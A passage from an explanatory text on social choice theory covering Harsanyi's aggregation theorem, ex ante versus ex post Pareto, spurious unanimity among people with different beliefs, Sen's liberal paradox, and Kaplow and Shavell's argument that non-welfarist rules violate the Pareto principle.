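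Sen and the Canadian economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that the U's may not measure welfare. Suppose Ann's welfare under the four policies is 144, 36, 9 and 4, but she dislikes risk and ranks gambles by the average square root of her welfare. An economist who watched her choices would give her utilities of 12, 6, 3 and 2, as before. If Ben and Cal rank gambles the same way, adding up these utilities means adding up square roots of welfare, which is a prioritarian formula. So the theorem supports utilitarianism only if a person's attitude to risk shows how much each outcome matters to them.

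Harsanyi assumed that people's choices between gambles show how much they value the outcomes. One defense is that people will risk more for things they value more. But people may also dislike risk itself, and then their choices don't accurately measure how much they value the outcomes. In 2016 Fleurbaey and Mongin defended the utilitarian reading of Harsanyi's result. They started with an observer who already adds up people's utilities when outcomes are certain, and then asked how that observer should treat risk. Someone who doubts that utilities should be added at all can accept their argument without becoming a utilitarian.

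### One good and a coin toss

Suppose there is a single dose of a medicine, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that in such cases tossing a coin is better than giving the good to Ann. But if giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben are equally good, a social ranking that follows expected utility must rank the toss as equally good too, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. Diamond concluded that the social ranking should not follow expected utility, even if each person's does.

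Suppose a third option, an experimental treatment, will cure both people if the coin lands heads and neither if it lands tails. Ann's utility comes first in each pair.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Lowest expected utility | Average of the lowest utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for the dose | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | ½ | 0 |
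| Use the experimental treatment | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |

All three options have an expected total of 1, so the equally weighted sum ranks them equally. The last two columns both use the worst-off rule, but apply it at different times. When applied to prospects (ex ante), the rule ranks the toss and the experimental treatment equally, and both above giving Ann the dose. The experimental treatment is best if the rule is applied to final outcomes (ex post), and the toss is then no better than giving Ann the dose, because somebody goes without either way.

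Both approaches face an objection. The ex post evaluator violates ex ante Pareto. If the single dose were slightly more effective, so that both people expected 0.51 from the toss, both would prefer the toss, but the evaluator would still choose the experimental treatment. The ex ante evaluator has trouble carrying out a plan. After the coin lands heads, Ann expects 1 and Ben expects 0, so the evaluator would want to toss again to make their expectations equal. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) reports this objection and a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal. They let decisions depend on the past, so the evaluator doesn't need to give Ben another chance once he has had one.

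An evaluator can also keep expected utility by including the chance in the description of the outcome. "Ben goes without, but had an even chance" is then a different outcome from "Ben goes without and never had a chance", and the evaluator can rank the first above the second. This works only if the chance matters in itself. Some philosophers, including David Wasserman, think that a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism. On that view, an evaluator who everyone knows is impartial has no reason to toss the coin.

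### Deciding as if fully informed

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) makes the strongest case for judging outcomes. Two ten-year-old children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second would leave one with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get either result. Each child's expected utility is therefore higher with the second medicine (0.825), so ex ante Pareto recommends it.

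Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa cares about equality as well as total welfare. If she knew which child the second medicine would favour, she would choose the first for the other child's sake. She doesn't know, but she knows that full information would lead her to the first medicine in either case, so they conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle requires less than expected utility, because it applies only when a fully informed evaluator would rank the two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be. It doesn't apply if only Adam needs treatment, since Teresa would then want the second medicine if it was going to work well for him and the first if it was not.

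A utilitarian can accept the principle and still choose the second medicine, which has a total of 1.65 in either case, against 1.6 for the first. The argument therefore works only for someone who would already give up some total welfare for equality when the outcome is certain. A defender of ex ante Pareto can reverse the argument. Each child's guardian, acting only in that child's interest, would choose the second medicine, so perhaps Teresa is wrong to sacrifice welfare for equality even when she knows who will lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians agree only because they lack information. A guardian who knew that his child would lose would object, and Teresa knows that one of the two children would lose.

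Another defence appeals to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults who understood the odds and wanted the second medicine, overruling them would seem disrespectful. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that preferences based on incomplete information may not deserve this respect, and that the medicine is Teresa's to give. The first answer is less convincing than the second, because patients who agree to a risky operation also lack full information, and we normally respect their decision. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone acting as each person's agent, as a doctor does, may have good reason to follow what each person wants.

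Public bodies are harder to classify. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But routine screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that the officials were partly agents of these women but also had a duty to consider how health is distributed, so the small expected benefit to each woman of skipping screening did not by itself determine what they should recommend.

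In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani defends a narrower version of the principle. What a person can expect may depend on how we describe them. Adam can expect 0.825 from the second medicine, but "the child who would lose from the second medicine" can expect only 0.65 from it, and that child may be Adam. The usual statement of ex ante Pareto doesn't specify which descriptions to use. Mahtani favours a reading on which one option is Pareto superior to another only if it is superior however we describe the people. The second medicine does not meet this condition, so the principle no longer conflicts with Teresa's view. The drawback is that the principle ranks fewer prospects.

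### Agreement based on different beliefs

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. Now suppose that Ann and Ben bet on an event E. Ann gains 10 units of utility and Ben loses 10 if E happens, and the reverse happens if it does not. Ann thinks E has a probability of 0.9, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Ben thinks the probability is 0.1, so he also expects to gain 8. Ex ante Pareto therefore ranks the bet above no bet. But if they shared any probability p for E, Ann would expect 20p − 10 and Ben would expect 10 − 20p, which add up to zero. Both want the bet only because they disagree about E, and at least one of them must have badly misjudged its probability.

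Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls agreement on an option spurious when it rests on conflicting beliefs and values. He gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group despises the country's traditional way of life and wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to destroy that way of life. The other group loves the traditional way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little more convenience. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to pay for the bridge.

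Mongin's argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. He says that a preference alone gives society no reason to act, since people may prefer things that are bad for them, such as smoking. If society is to follow people's preferences, it must rely on the reasons behind them, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between those reasons when they conflict. Mongin concludes that society must decide about the bridge on other grounds, not that it should reject it. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, makes a related complaint. He calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it uses people's preferences, rather than what is good for them, to judge what is good.

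Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the traditional way of life to end, enough to put up with the poor being more comfortable. The other wants to help the poor, even though it regrets losing the traditional way of life. Mongin considers their agreement spurious as well. This is less persuasive, because ordinary cooperation often looks the same. If Ann wants a path for cycling and Ben wants it for walking his dog, and each finds the other's use a slight nuisance, their different reasons hardly count against building it. In the bet, by contrast, Ann's and Ben's beliefs cannot both be accurate, and one of them will lose.

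### Averaging beliefs and adding utilities

Averaging people's probabilities and adding their weighted utilities gives society its own beliefs and values, but the resulting ranking can violate ex ante Pareto when people disagree about both facts and values. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed this in 1979, and Mongin proved a more general version in 1995. If people share probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem supports adding their weighted utilities. If they share utilities, averaging their probabilities is compatible with ex ante Pareto, because an option that is better on both Ann's probabilities and Ben's is also better on any average of the two.

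The bet shows why, since with equal weights its total is zero whether or not E happens. Society must therefore be indifferent to the bet whatever probability it gives to E, but weak Pareto requires society to prefer it. If arranging the bet also took 1 unit from each person, both would still expect to gain 7, while the total would be certain to fall by 2.

The same problem arises with unequal weights. If Ann's utility counts twice as much as Ben's, let her stake be 10 and his 20. The weighted total is again zero whether or not E happens, and both people still want to bet. The problem also arises when their beliefs are closer. Suppose Ann gives E a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.6. If Ann gains 1 from Ben when E happens and loses 3 to him when it does not, each expects to gain 0.6. For any positive weights and any difference in beliefs, some bet of this kind will attract both people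 and leave the weighted total unchanged.

Society could avoid the contradiction by giving one person no weight. Mongin's theorem includes technical conditions which ensure that people's beliefs and values differ enough. Under these conditions, weak Pareto leads to a dictatorship, in which society adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and strong Pareto leads to a contradiction. The result applies to a government, a panel of experts or an AI system that serves several people with different beliefs. Mongin reports that most writers would respond by restricting ex ante Pareto and keeping expected utility for society. If spurious agreement carries no weight, that is a reason to restrict ex ante Pareto that does not depend on the theorem.

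### Restricting the principle

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he dies. Each agrees only because he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, so they cannot both be right. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if there is no duel.

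They solve this by applying the principle only to what they call lotteries, options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Surprisingly, a condition about shared probabilities determines what society believes when people disagree. The proof starts from a simple case. If everyone thinks an event has a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. Society must then be indifferent too, so its probability must also be one half.

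This restores a way of combining everyone's beliefs and values, but averaging beliefs can be a mistake even when everyone agrees. In Mongin's example, an urn holds 100 balls, 10 of them white, and Ann and Ben each draw one in private and put it back. Let E be the event that they drew an even number of white balls in total (none or two). Ann draws a white ball, so she thinks E has happened only if Ben drew one too, which has a probability of 10 per cent. Ben also draws a white ball and reaches the same figure. Any average of their probabilities is therefore 10 per cent, but an observer who knows the set-up can infer from their answers that both balls were white, so E is certain.

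If Ann and Ben heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion, and averaging would do no harm. A builder should therefore let people share what they know before combining their probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes the restricted condition because it can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information. The paper adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool the information.

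We might separate the question of what is likely to happen, which depends on evidence, from the ethical question of how to weigh people's interests. Peter Hammond and other economists of the "ex post school" do this by applying the Pareto principle to outcomes and letting society use its own probabilities. This avoids the problems in the bet, duel and urn examples, but Mongin complains that they do not explain where society's probabilities should come from. He also takes seriously an objection by Broome and others that outcomes are never final. For example, a bridge is an outcome of the decision to build it, but it also has uncertain consequences about which people disagree.

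Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, set themselves a smaller task. They do not construct a complete social ranking, but ask which unanimous changes deserve to count as improvements. Their answer has two conditions:

- everyone whom the change affects prefers it, given their own beliefs;
- there is at least one probability distribution such that, if all these people believed it, they would all still prefer the change.

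The bet between Ann and Ben fails the second condition, because at any probability they might share, at least one of them would not expect to gain. An example in their article about a start-up meets it. Agnes has an idea that will make $10 million or lose $1 million. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30 per cent, but he is willing to invest $1 million in return for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree about the odds, but this is not the reason for the deal, since both would still want it if Barry shared Agnes's optimism.

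Gilboa and colleagues proved that a change meets the second condition exactly when, for every way of weighting the people it affects, their weighted total utility rises in at least one possible state of the world. Checking this requires knowing people's utilities but not their beliefs. The bet fails because, with equal weights, the gains and losses sum to zero whether or not E happens. The set of Pareto optimal states is larger under this criterion, because fewer changes count as improvements. The first welfare theorem still holds, but the second does not.

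The shared belief in the second condition may be one that nobody holds. Suppose the winner of the bet still gains 10 but the loser loses only 2. If both use a probability of one half, each expects to gain 4, so the bet passes. But under Ann's probability of 0.9, Ben expects to lose 0.8. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. This bet fails that test. The looser test interferes less with people's choices, and its supporters argue that if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong. But the looser test can approve a trade that each party thinks is a mistake by the other.

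Defenders of the unrestricted principle can object that beliefs deserve the same treatment as tastes. Suppose Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. Each has one apple and one banana, so both gain if Alice takes the apples and Bob takes the bananas. Suppose also that Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they each bet a dollar on the price. The two trades have the same mathematical form. Some economists also regard probabilities and utilities only as devices for describing a person's choices, and on that view there is no reason to approve the first trade and question the second. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent. They reply that we ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and that nobody will ever prove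 Alice wrong about apples, whereas either Ann or Bill will lose the bet.

### Several probabilities at once

Ann and Ben might be less confident and treat a range of probabilities as reasonable. Suppose each prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in their range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that, under ex ante Pareto, a society that ranks options in the same way must still add weighted utilities, and its range of probabilities must lie within that of each person with positive weight. If Ann's range for E is 40 to 60 per cent and Ben's is 50 to 70, society can use 50 to 60. If their ranges do not overlap, at least one of them must have zero weight.

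Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. He gives each person a function c, which is zero for the probabilities that the person finds most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. The person considers f at least as good as g if, for every probability p,

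expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g.

The less plausible p is, therefore, the more strongly it has to count against f to prevent the preference. Nakamura proves that ex ante Pareto requires society's own function c₀ to satisfy c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i, where aᵢ is the person's weight. Society must find at least one p most plausible, so that c₀(p) = 0, and everyone with a positive weight must then also have cᵢ(p) = 0. If Ann finds 50 per cent most plausible and Ben finds 51 per cent most plausible, society has to give one of them zero weight, even if they take almost the same range seriously. Preferences of this kind can also violate transitivity, so they may not give a usable ranking.

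*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) combines ex ante Pareto with a requirement that sounds equally harmless, that society should consider x at least as good as y only if somebody does. Ex ante Pareto limits how many probability distributions society can take seriously, whereas the new condition forces society to be less decisive than each person who has a positive weight. Society can satisfy both conditions and give everyone a positive weight only if they all hold the same single probability distribution. The proof constructs a pair of options on which people agree for conflicting reasons, so the result is another argument for restricting ex ante Pareto. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies the corresponding problem when the probabilities are known but people are undecided about values.

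A builder who gives up ex ante Pareto in cases of spurious agreement can use a range of probabilities without ignoring anyone. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society's range contains only weighted averages of people's own probabilities, so it adds no uncertainty beyond their disagreement. Suppose Ann thinks policy G has a 90 per cent chance of turning out like A, and Ben thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. If the builder adds utilities, G scores between 15.2 and 16.8, always above C's 13, so the builder doesn't need to decide who is right. If the builder scores each outcome by the product of utilities, G scores between 51.6 and 80.4. C's 72 lies inside that range, so the choice depends on whether Ann or Ben is closer to the truth.

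## Whether anything besides welfare should count

Suppose Ann is poor and Ben is rich, with utilities of 4 and 10. The government could tax Ben and give the money to Ann, which would change their utilities to 8 and 7. Or it could let Ann torture Ben, and she is so sadistic that their utilities would again be 8 and 7. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) reports that Sen used a case like this against welfarism. The two states contain the same utilities, so a welfarist must rank them equally, whether by the sum, leximin or any other formula. Anyone who thinks the tax is better must rely on some other fact about the states, such as the source of Ann's pleasure.

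In symbols, welfarism requires a single ranking Q of lists of utilities such that, for every profile of utility functions and any two states x and y,

x R y if and only if (U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)) Q (U₁(y), …, Uₙ(y)).

For the utilitarian rule, for example, Q compares the totals of the two lists. Nothing else about x and y enters the formula.

### How three mild conditions lead to welfarism

Economists proved in the 1970s that welfarism follows from conditions that look much weaker. When there are at least three states, any rule that always produces an ordering and satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto indifference and independence must be welfarist. Pareto indifference here means that two states are equally good if each person has the same utility in both, and independence means that the ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two.

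The proof shows that the rule must rank two pairs of states the same way if their utilities match. Suppose that in one profile the tax gives (8, 7), the present state gives (4, 10), and society ranks the tax higher. In another profile, torture gives (8, 7) and a fourth state, w, gives (4, 10).

1. By unrestricted domain, there is a third profile in which the tax and torture both give (8, 7), while the present state and w both give (4, 10).
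2. By independence, society ranks the tax above the present state in this third profile, as it did in the first.
3. By Pareto indifference, the tax ties with torture in the third profile, and the present state ties with w. Since the ranking is transitive, torture ranks above w.
4. By independence again, torture ranks above w in the second profile.

If the two pairs share a state, the same argument works in stages, going through a third state. The lists of utilities therefore determine every comparison.

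The strong claim comes from Pareto indifference. Consider a rule that adds up utilities and subtracts 1 for a broken promise. It violates Pareto indifference but meets the other two conditions, because whether a state involves a broken promise does not vary with the profile. Pareto indifference seems harmless if utility represents everything a person cares about, including moral concerns, since a tie then means that nobody minds the broken promise. But if utility measures how well off people are, each person may be equally well off in two states while everyone thinks that one of them is wrong. Pareto indifference would still require the rule to rank the two states equally.

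Even so, the condition applies only to ties. No two of the four policies in the running example give the same list of utilities, so on its own the condition doesn't affect how they are ranked. Chang's second article, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), points out that someone can agree to ignore fairness when everyone is indifferent without agreeing to ignore it when people disagree. Unrestricted domain and independence together extend the condition to disagreements, because unrestricted domain allows a profile with the necessary ties and independence applies the ranking from that profile to the original one.

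### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen also argued against weak Pareto, a principle most critics of welfarism would be happy to keep. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the subject of a British obscenity trial in 1960. There are three states: Prude reads the book (p), Lewd reads it (l), or nobody does (o).

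| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | o | p | l |
| Lewd | p | l | o |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from Prude having to read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher G. A. Cohen writes that Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

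A liberal would presumably let each man decide what he reads. Outcomes o and p differ only in whether Prude reads the book, and he would rather not, so o ranks above p. Outcomes l and o differ only in whether Lewd reads it, and he wants to, so l ranks above o. But both men prefer p to l, so weak Pareto ranks p above l. These rankings form a cycle, with p above l, l above o, and o above p.

Sen's general theorem assumes only a little liberty, a condition he calls minimal liberalism. At least two people must each have at least one pair of states for which society strictly prefers whichever state they strictly prefer. No rule can satisfy this condition along with unrestricted domain and weak Pareto and always have a best option. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not assume independence or a transitive social ranking.

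The same conflict can arise when the two personal choices have no state in common, unlike those in Sen's story. Suppose Ann has the right to decide between x and y, and Ben between z and w. From best to worst, Ann ranks the states w, x, y, z, and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Ann's right requires society to rank x above y, and Ben's requires it to rank z above w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle requires society to do the same. The social ranking is again a cycle: x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x.

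Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, although he saw something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject its members' unanimous preferences.

### Replies to the paradox

Hillinger and Lapham denied that Sen's condition had much to do with liberalism. They saw no presumption in favour of individual choice once it affects other people's welfare. Prude suffers if Lewd reads the book, so on their view Lewd has no special claim to decide. Sen (1971) replied that this kind of liberalism protects a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. It is consistent with the Pareto principle because it requires nothing that the Pareto principle does not already require. The usual problem for a liberal is what to do when others, perhaps even everyone else, object to what a person reads or wears, and Hillinger and Lapham's principle does not address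 that.

One could instead restrict the domain, since the paradox disappears if Prude and Lewd care only about their own reading. But people do have nosy preferences, and a right that protects Lewd only when nobody minds what he reads is not worth much to him. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) argues that the same paradox arises for republican freedom, which means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, and that restricting the domain is not an easy way out for republicans. Their freedom is meant to be secure whatever other people want.

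Others reply that people can trade their rights. Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will leave it alone, and both would prefer this to letting Lewd read it. A liberal has no obvious reason to forbid the deal. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unopened, so somebody would have to check that he was reading it. Enforcing the contract might take away more liberty than the original rights protected. The reply also relies on actual consent, whereas the Pareto principle depends only on preferences. It ranks p above l even if the two men have never met, or if Prude thinks it beneath him to bargain over such things.

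Gibbard proposed in 1974 to make rights conditional on the other choices people would make. Prude has a right to o over p. But if he uses it, Lewd can use his own right to move from o to l, which Prude likes less than p. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude's right as waived. Lewd keeps his right, since the only further step from l is to p, which he likes best. The social ranking is then p, l, o, without a cycle. The rule avoids the contradiction by keeping the Pareto principle and limiting rights, so Prude loses his right without having agreed to give it up.

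Conditional rights also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the book is in a language that Lewd cannot read, so l is impossible. Prude then has no reason to give up his right, and o ranks above p. If Lewd learns the language, the order reverses, although neither man has changed his mind about o and p. Chang, who defends a version of this approach, accepts that it violates independence.

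A different reply, which began with Robert Nozick in 1974, is that a right is a permission to act and does not rank social states. Prude and Lewd may each choose whether to read, and their choices determine the outcome. An example by Gibbard shows the advantage of this view. Ann wants her front door to be the same colour as Ben's, and Ben wants his to be different. If Ann's right made her decisive between any two states that differ only in her door, and Ben had the same right over his, their rights would produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. If each has only permission to paint their own door, there is no contradiction, though one of them will be disappointed.

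But permissions do not guarantee a result that people like. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book and, regardless of what the other does, Prude prefers not to read it and Lewd prefers to read it. Lewd reads it and Prude does not, yet both would still prefer that Prude read it and Lewd not. Someone who models rights as permissions has to accept this outcome or interfere with it, so the conflict between liberty and unanimity remains. They must also decide which actions to permit, which is easy for reading but harder for smoking in a shared office, where the decision depends on the consequences.

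Sen suggested in 1976 weakening the Pareto principle instead. A person may have a preference and still not want it to count. Lewd might hope that Prude reads the book but think that the choice is Prude's to make. If the Pareto principle uses only the preferences that people want counted, there is no cycle as long as at least one of the two men respects the other's rights in this way. The proposal fits the way many tolerant people think, but it does not remove the cycle when both men insist that their preferences count.

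### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Sen used the conflict to limit the Pareto principle. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued for leaving redistribution to taxes, kept the principle and rejected counting anything except welfare. Their argument in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) can be illustrated with a rule that adds Ann's and Ben's utilities and subtracts 1 for a broken promise.

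| State | Ann | Ben | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Promise broken | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Promise broken, both better off | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The rule ranks the first state above the third, although Ann and Ben both prefer the third. The same conflict arises with a penalty of only 0.1. If both people have a welfare of 5.04 when the promise is broken, that state scores 9.98, which is still below the first state's 10.

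The general proof has the same structure.

1. If a rule's scores do not depend only on utilities, there must be two states with the same utilities and different scores. Call the one with the higher score V and the other W.
2. Give everyone in W a little more of some good that they all want. Everyone is now better off than in W, and therefore better off than in V.
3. If the extra amount is small enough, the improved state still scores less than V. The rule then ranks V above a state that everyone prefers, which violates weak Pareto.

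Step 2 assumes that there is a good that everyone always wants more of. Step 3 assumes continuity, meaning that the score rises without jumps as people get more of that good. Given both assumptions, anyone who accepts weak Pareto must also accept Pareto indifference.

In a reply to critics under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) list the principles they had in mind. These include rewarding people on merit, making the punishment fit the crime, treating equals equally in taxation, and judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. Kaplow and Shavell do count people's moral feelings. If Ann is upset by broken promises, her utility is already lower in a state that contains one, and they object to any further deduction for the broken promise itself.

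In 2003 Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang published a comment that accepted the proof but disputed the claim in the paper's title. The proof concerns a society with one profile of utility functions, whereas welfarism in social choice theory requires the same ranking of utility lists for every profile. Suppose one society adds up utilities because its wealth came from honest trade, and another uses the worst-off rule because its wealth came from conquest. Within each society, the ranking depends only on utilities, so the proof doesn't rule out either ranking. But history determines which formula applies, so the method as a whole is not welfarist. Ruling it out would require further assumptions, such as independence.

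Kaplow and Shavell agreed in their reply, but considered the point irrelevant to their purpose. They argued that someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime wants this to affect decisions within a society, and would not be satisfied if every society looked only at utilities but used a different formula. They are right about most familiar ideas of fairness, but their proof still does not cover rules whose scores can change discontinuously.

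### Keeping both fairness and unanimity

If we give up continuity, we can easily satisfy weak Pareto and still give some weight to promises. The simplest way, which Chang mentions, is to use fairness as a tiebreaker. If we rank states by the sum of welfare and prefer kept promises when two sums are equal, keeping the promise at (5, 5) beats breaking it at (5, 5) but loses to breaking it at (5.4, 5.4). Promises then matter only in exact ties, however, which hardly ever occur.

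Giving fairness a larger role is harder. Someone constructing a social welfare function might follow unanimous preferences where they exist, otherwise rank states where promises are kept above states where they are broken, and use the sum of welfare only when promises do not distinguish the states. The following four states test this rule.

| State | Promise | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
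| x | kept | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| y | broken | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| z | broken | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| w | kept | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Everyone prefers y to x, so y ranks above x. Both x and w keep the promise, and x has the higher total welfare, so x ranks above w. Ann and Ben disagree about w and y, so w ranks above y because it keeps the promise, and this makes the ranking cyclic.

Chang avoids this by starting from the fairest available state, which everyone is entitled to unless all agree to give it up. Suppose x is the fairest, because it keeps the promise and has a higher sum than w. States that everyone prefers to x rank above it, and all other states rank below it. In one version, a welfarist formula orders the states within each group. If that formula is the sum, the ranking is y, x, z, w. The rule puts z below x despite its higher total, because Ben does not agree to give up x. If the promise were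 kept in z and broken in x, z would be the fairest state and rank first, although nobody's utility had changed. The rule is therefore not welfarist, but it never ranks a state above one that everyone prefers to it.

This rule has two drawbacks. If Ben's utility in z rises from just below 5 to just above 5, z jumps from third place to first, because everyone now prefers it to x. The rule also violates independence. If x becomes unavailable, w is the fairest state left. Both people prefer z to w, but Ann prefers w to y, so the new ranking is z, w, y, which changes the order of the three remaining states.

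Kaplow and Shavell objected that, under such a rule, even a tiny saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answered that this happens only when everybody, including the victims of the unfairness, prefers the saving. Kaplow and Shavell also called violations of independence absurd, and gave the example of a rich man, Bill, who could veto a change that would save everyone else from starvation. Chang replied that the absurdity comes from a theory of fairness that entitles Bill to his position while others starve, and that a reasonable theory would not have chosen that state as the fairest.

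This reply is persuasive, but the main task is still to choose a theory of fairness. Chang expects that in practice his more elaborate ranking would almost always lead to the same choices as the underlying theory, partly because information about everyone's preferences is expensive to collect. In a population of millions, there will also seldom be an alternative that everyone prefers to the fairest state. A believer in fairness can therefore respect unanimity and rarely have to choose differently, but doing so settles few of the disputes about what is fair.

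Kaplow and Shavell put more weight on what they call the symmetric case, where everyone has the same income, preferences and risks. Suppose every driver is equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, and a rule that makes injurers pay adds £50 to each driver's expected costs with no other effect. Every driver would be better off on average without the rule, whatever its merits as corrective justice. Chang replies that the drivers could unanimously waive the rule, and that the case shows little about a world where people's positions differ. The example also relies on ex ante Pareto. The drivers agree because none yet knows who will be a victim, so the reasons for judging final outcomes instead apply here too.

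### What the proof leaves unproved

Kaplow and Shavell said that any non-welfarist method will sometimes lead to choices that make everyone worse off. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, denies that they proved this. The Pareto principle ranks states, and a ranking of states becomes a recommendation only for a consequentialist, who thinks the right policy is the one with the best outcome. Someone can think that breaking a promise is wrong without thinking that the world is better if the promise is kept. Kaplow and Shavell themselves say that most notions of fairness are not consequentialist. Even a consequentialist would make everyone worse off only if they actually had to choose between the two states in the proof. For that choice to arise, there would have to be a good that everyone wants in any amount, however tiny, and that the government can hand out in exactly the right quantity.

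Taggart also argues that the proof gives no independent reason to accept welfarism. It shows that certain rules violate weak Pareto, which is an objection to them only if weak Pareto is true. In his view, people who think facts other than utility can affect how good a state is have little reason to believe that a state where everyone is better off is always better.

This goes too far. Many people who care about fairness also find it hard to accept a ranking that goes against everyone's preferences. Sen, for example, called the idea of unanimity very central. The proof usefully shows that they cannot keep both a continuous penalty for broken promises and weak Pareto, but it gives no reason to give up one rather than the other.

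Taggart also objects to how welfare economics treats moral feelings. Kaplow and Shavell compare a taste for fairness to a taste for wine, and an economic model of punishment can include the satisfaction people get from seeing criminals suffer. But someone who believes in just punishment thinks that what the criminal deserves is itself a reason to punish, and is not asking the government for this satisfaction. If we count only the feeling, the principle's weight depends on how many people hold it, and it has none if nobody does.

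### Which preferences deserve weight

Anyone who decides that only welfare counts still has to say which preferences contribute to it. Chang repeats a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a minority is present. Suppose that removing 1,000 people would lower the utility of each by 100 units and raise the utility of each member of the majority by 0.01. Removal would then increase total utility if the majority were larger than 10 million.

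R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, dismissed such cases as unrealistic because no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. But Chang points out that, with the numbers above, a large majority is enough even if its desires are not intense. Leximin would forbid the removal if the victims ended up worst off, so Williams's case counts more against summing welfare than against welfarism in general. Sen's torture example, though, also counts against leximin.

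The usual response is to filter preferences before counting them, which the political theorist Robert Goodin calls laundering. Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preference about how other people should fare, because doing so gives extra weight to people whom others favour. In Sen's example, Dworkin's filter removes what Prude and Lewd want for each other, leaving Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it. Both wishes favour l over p, so unanimity now supports the liberal outcome instead of opposing it.

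That filter also removes a mother's wish for her son to be safe, and a rich person's wish for the poor to be fed. A builder could exclude only hostile preferences about others, but people will disagree about which those are. Prude, for example, would say he wants to keep the book from Lewd for Lewd's own good.

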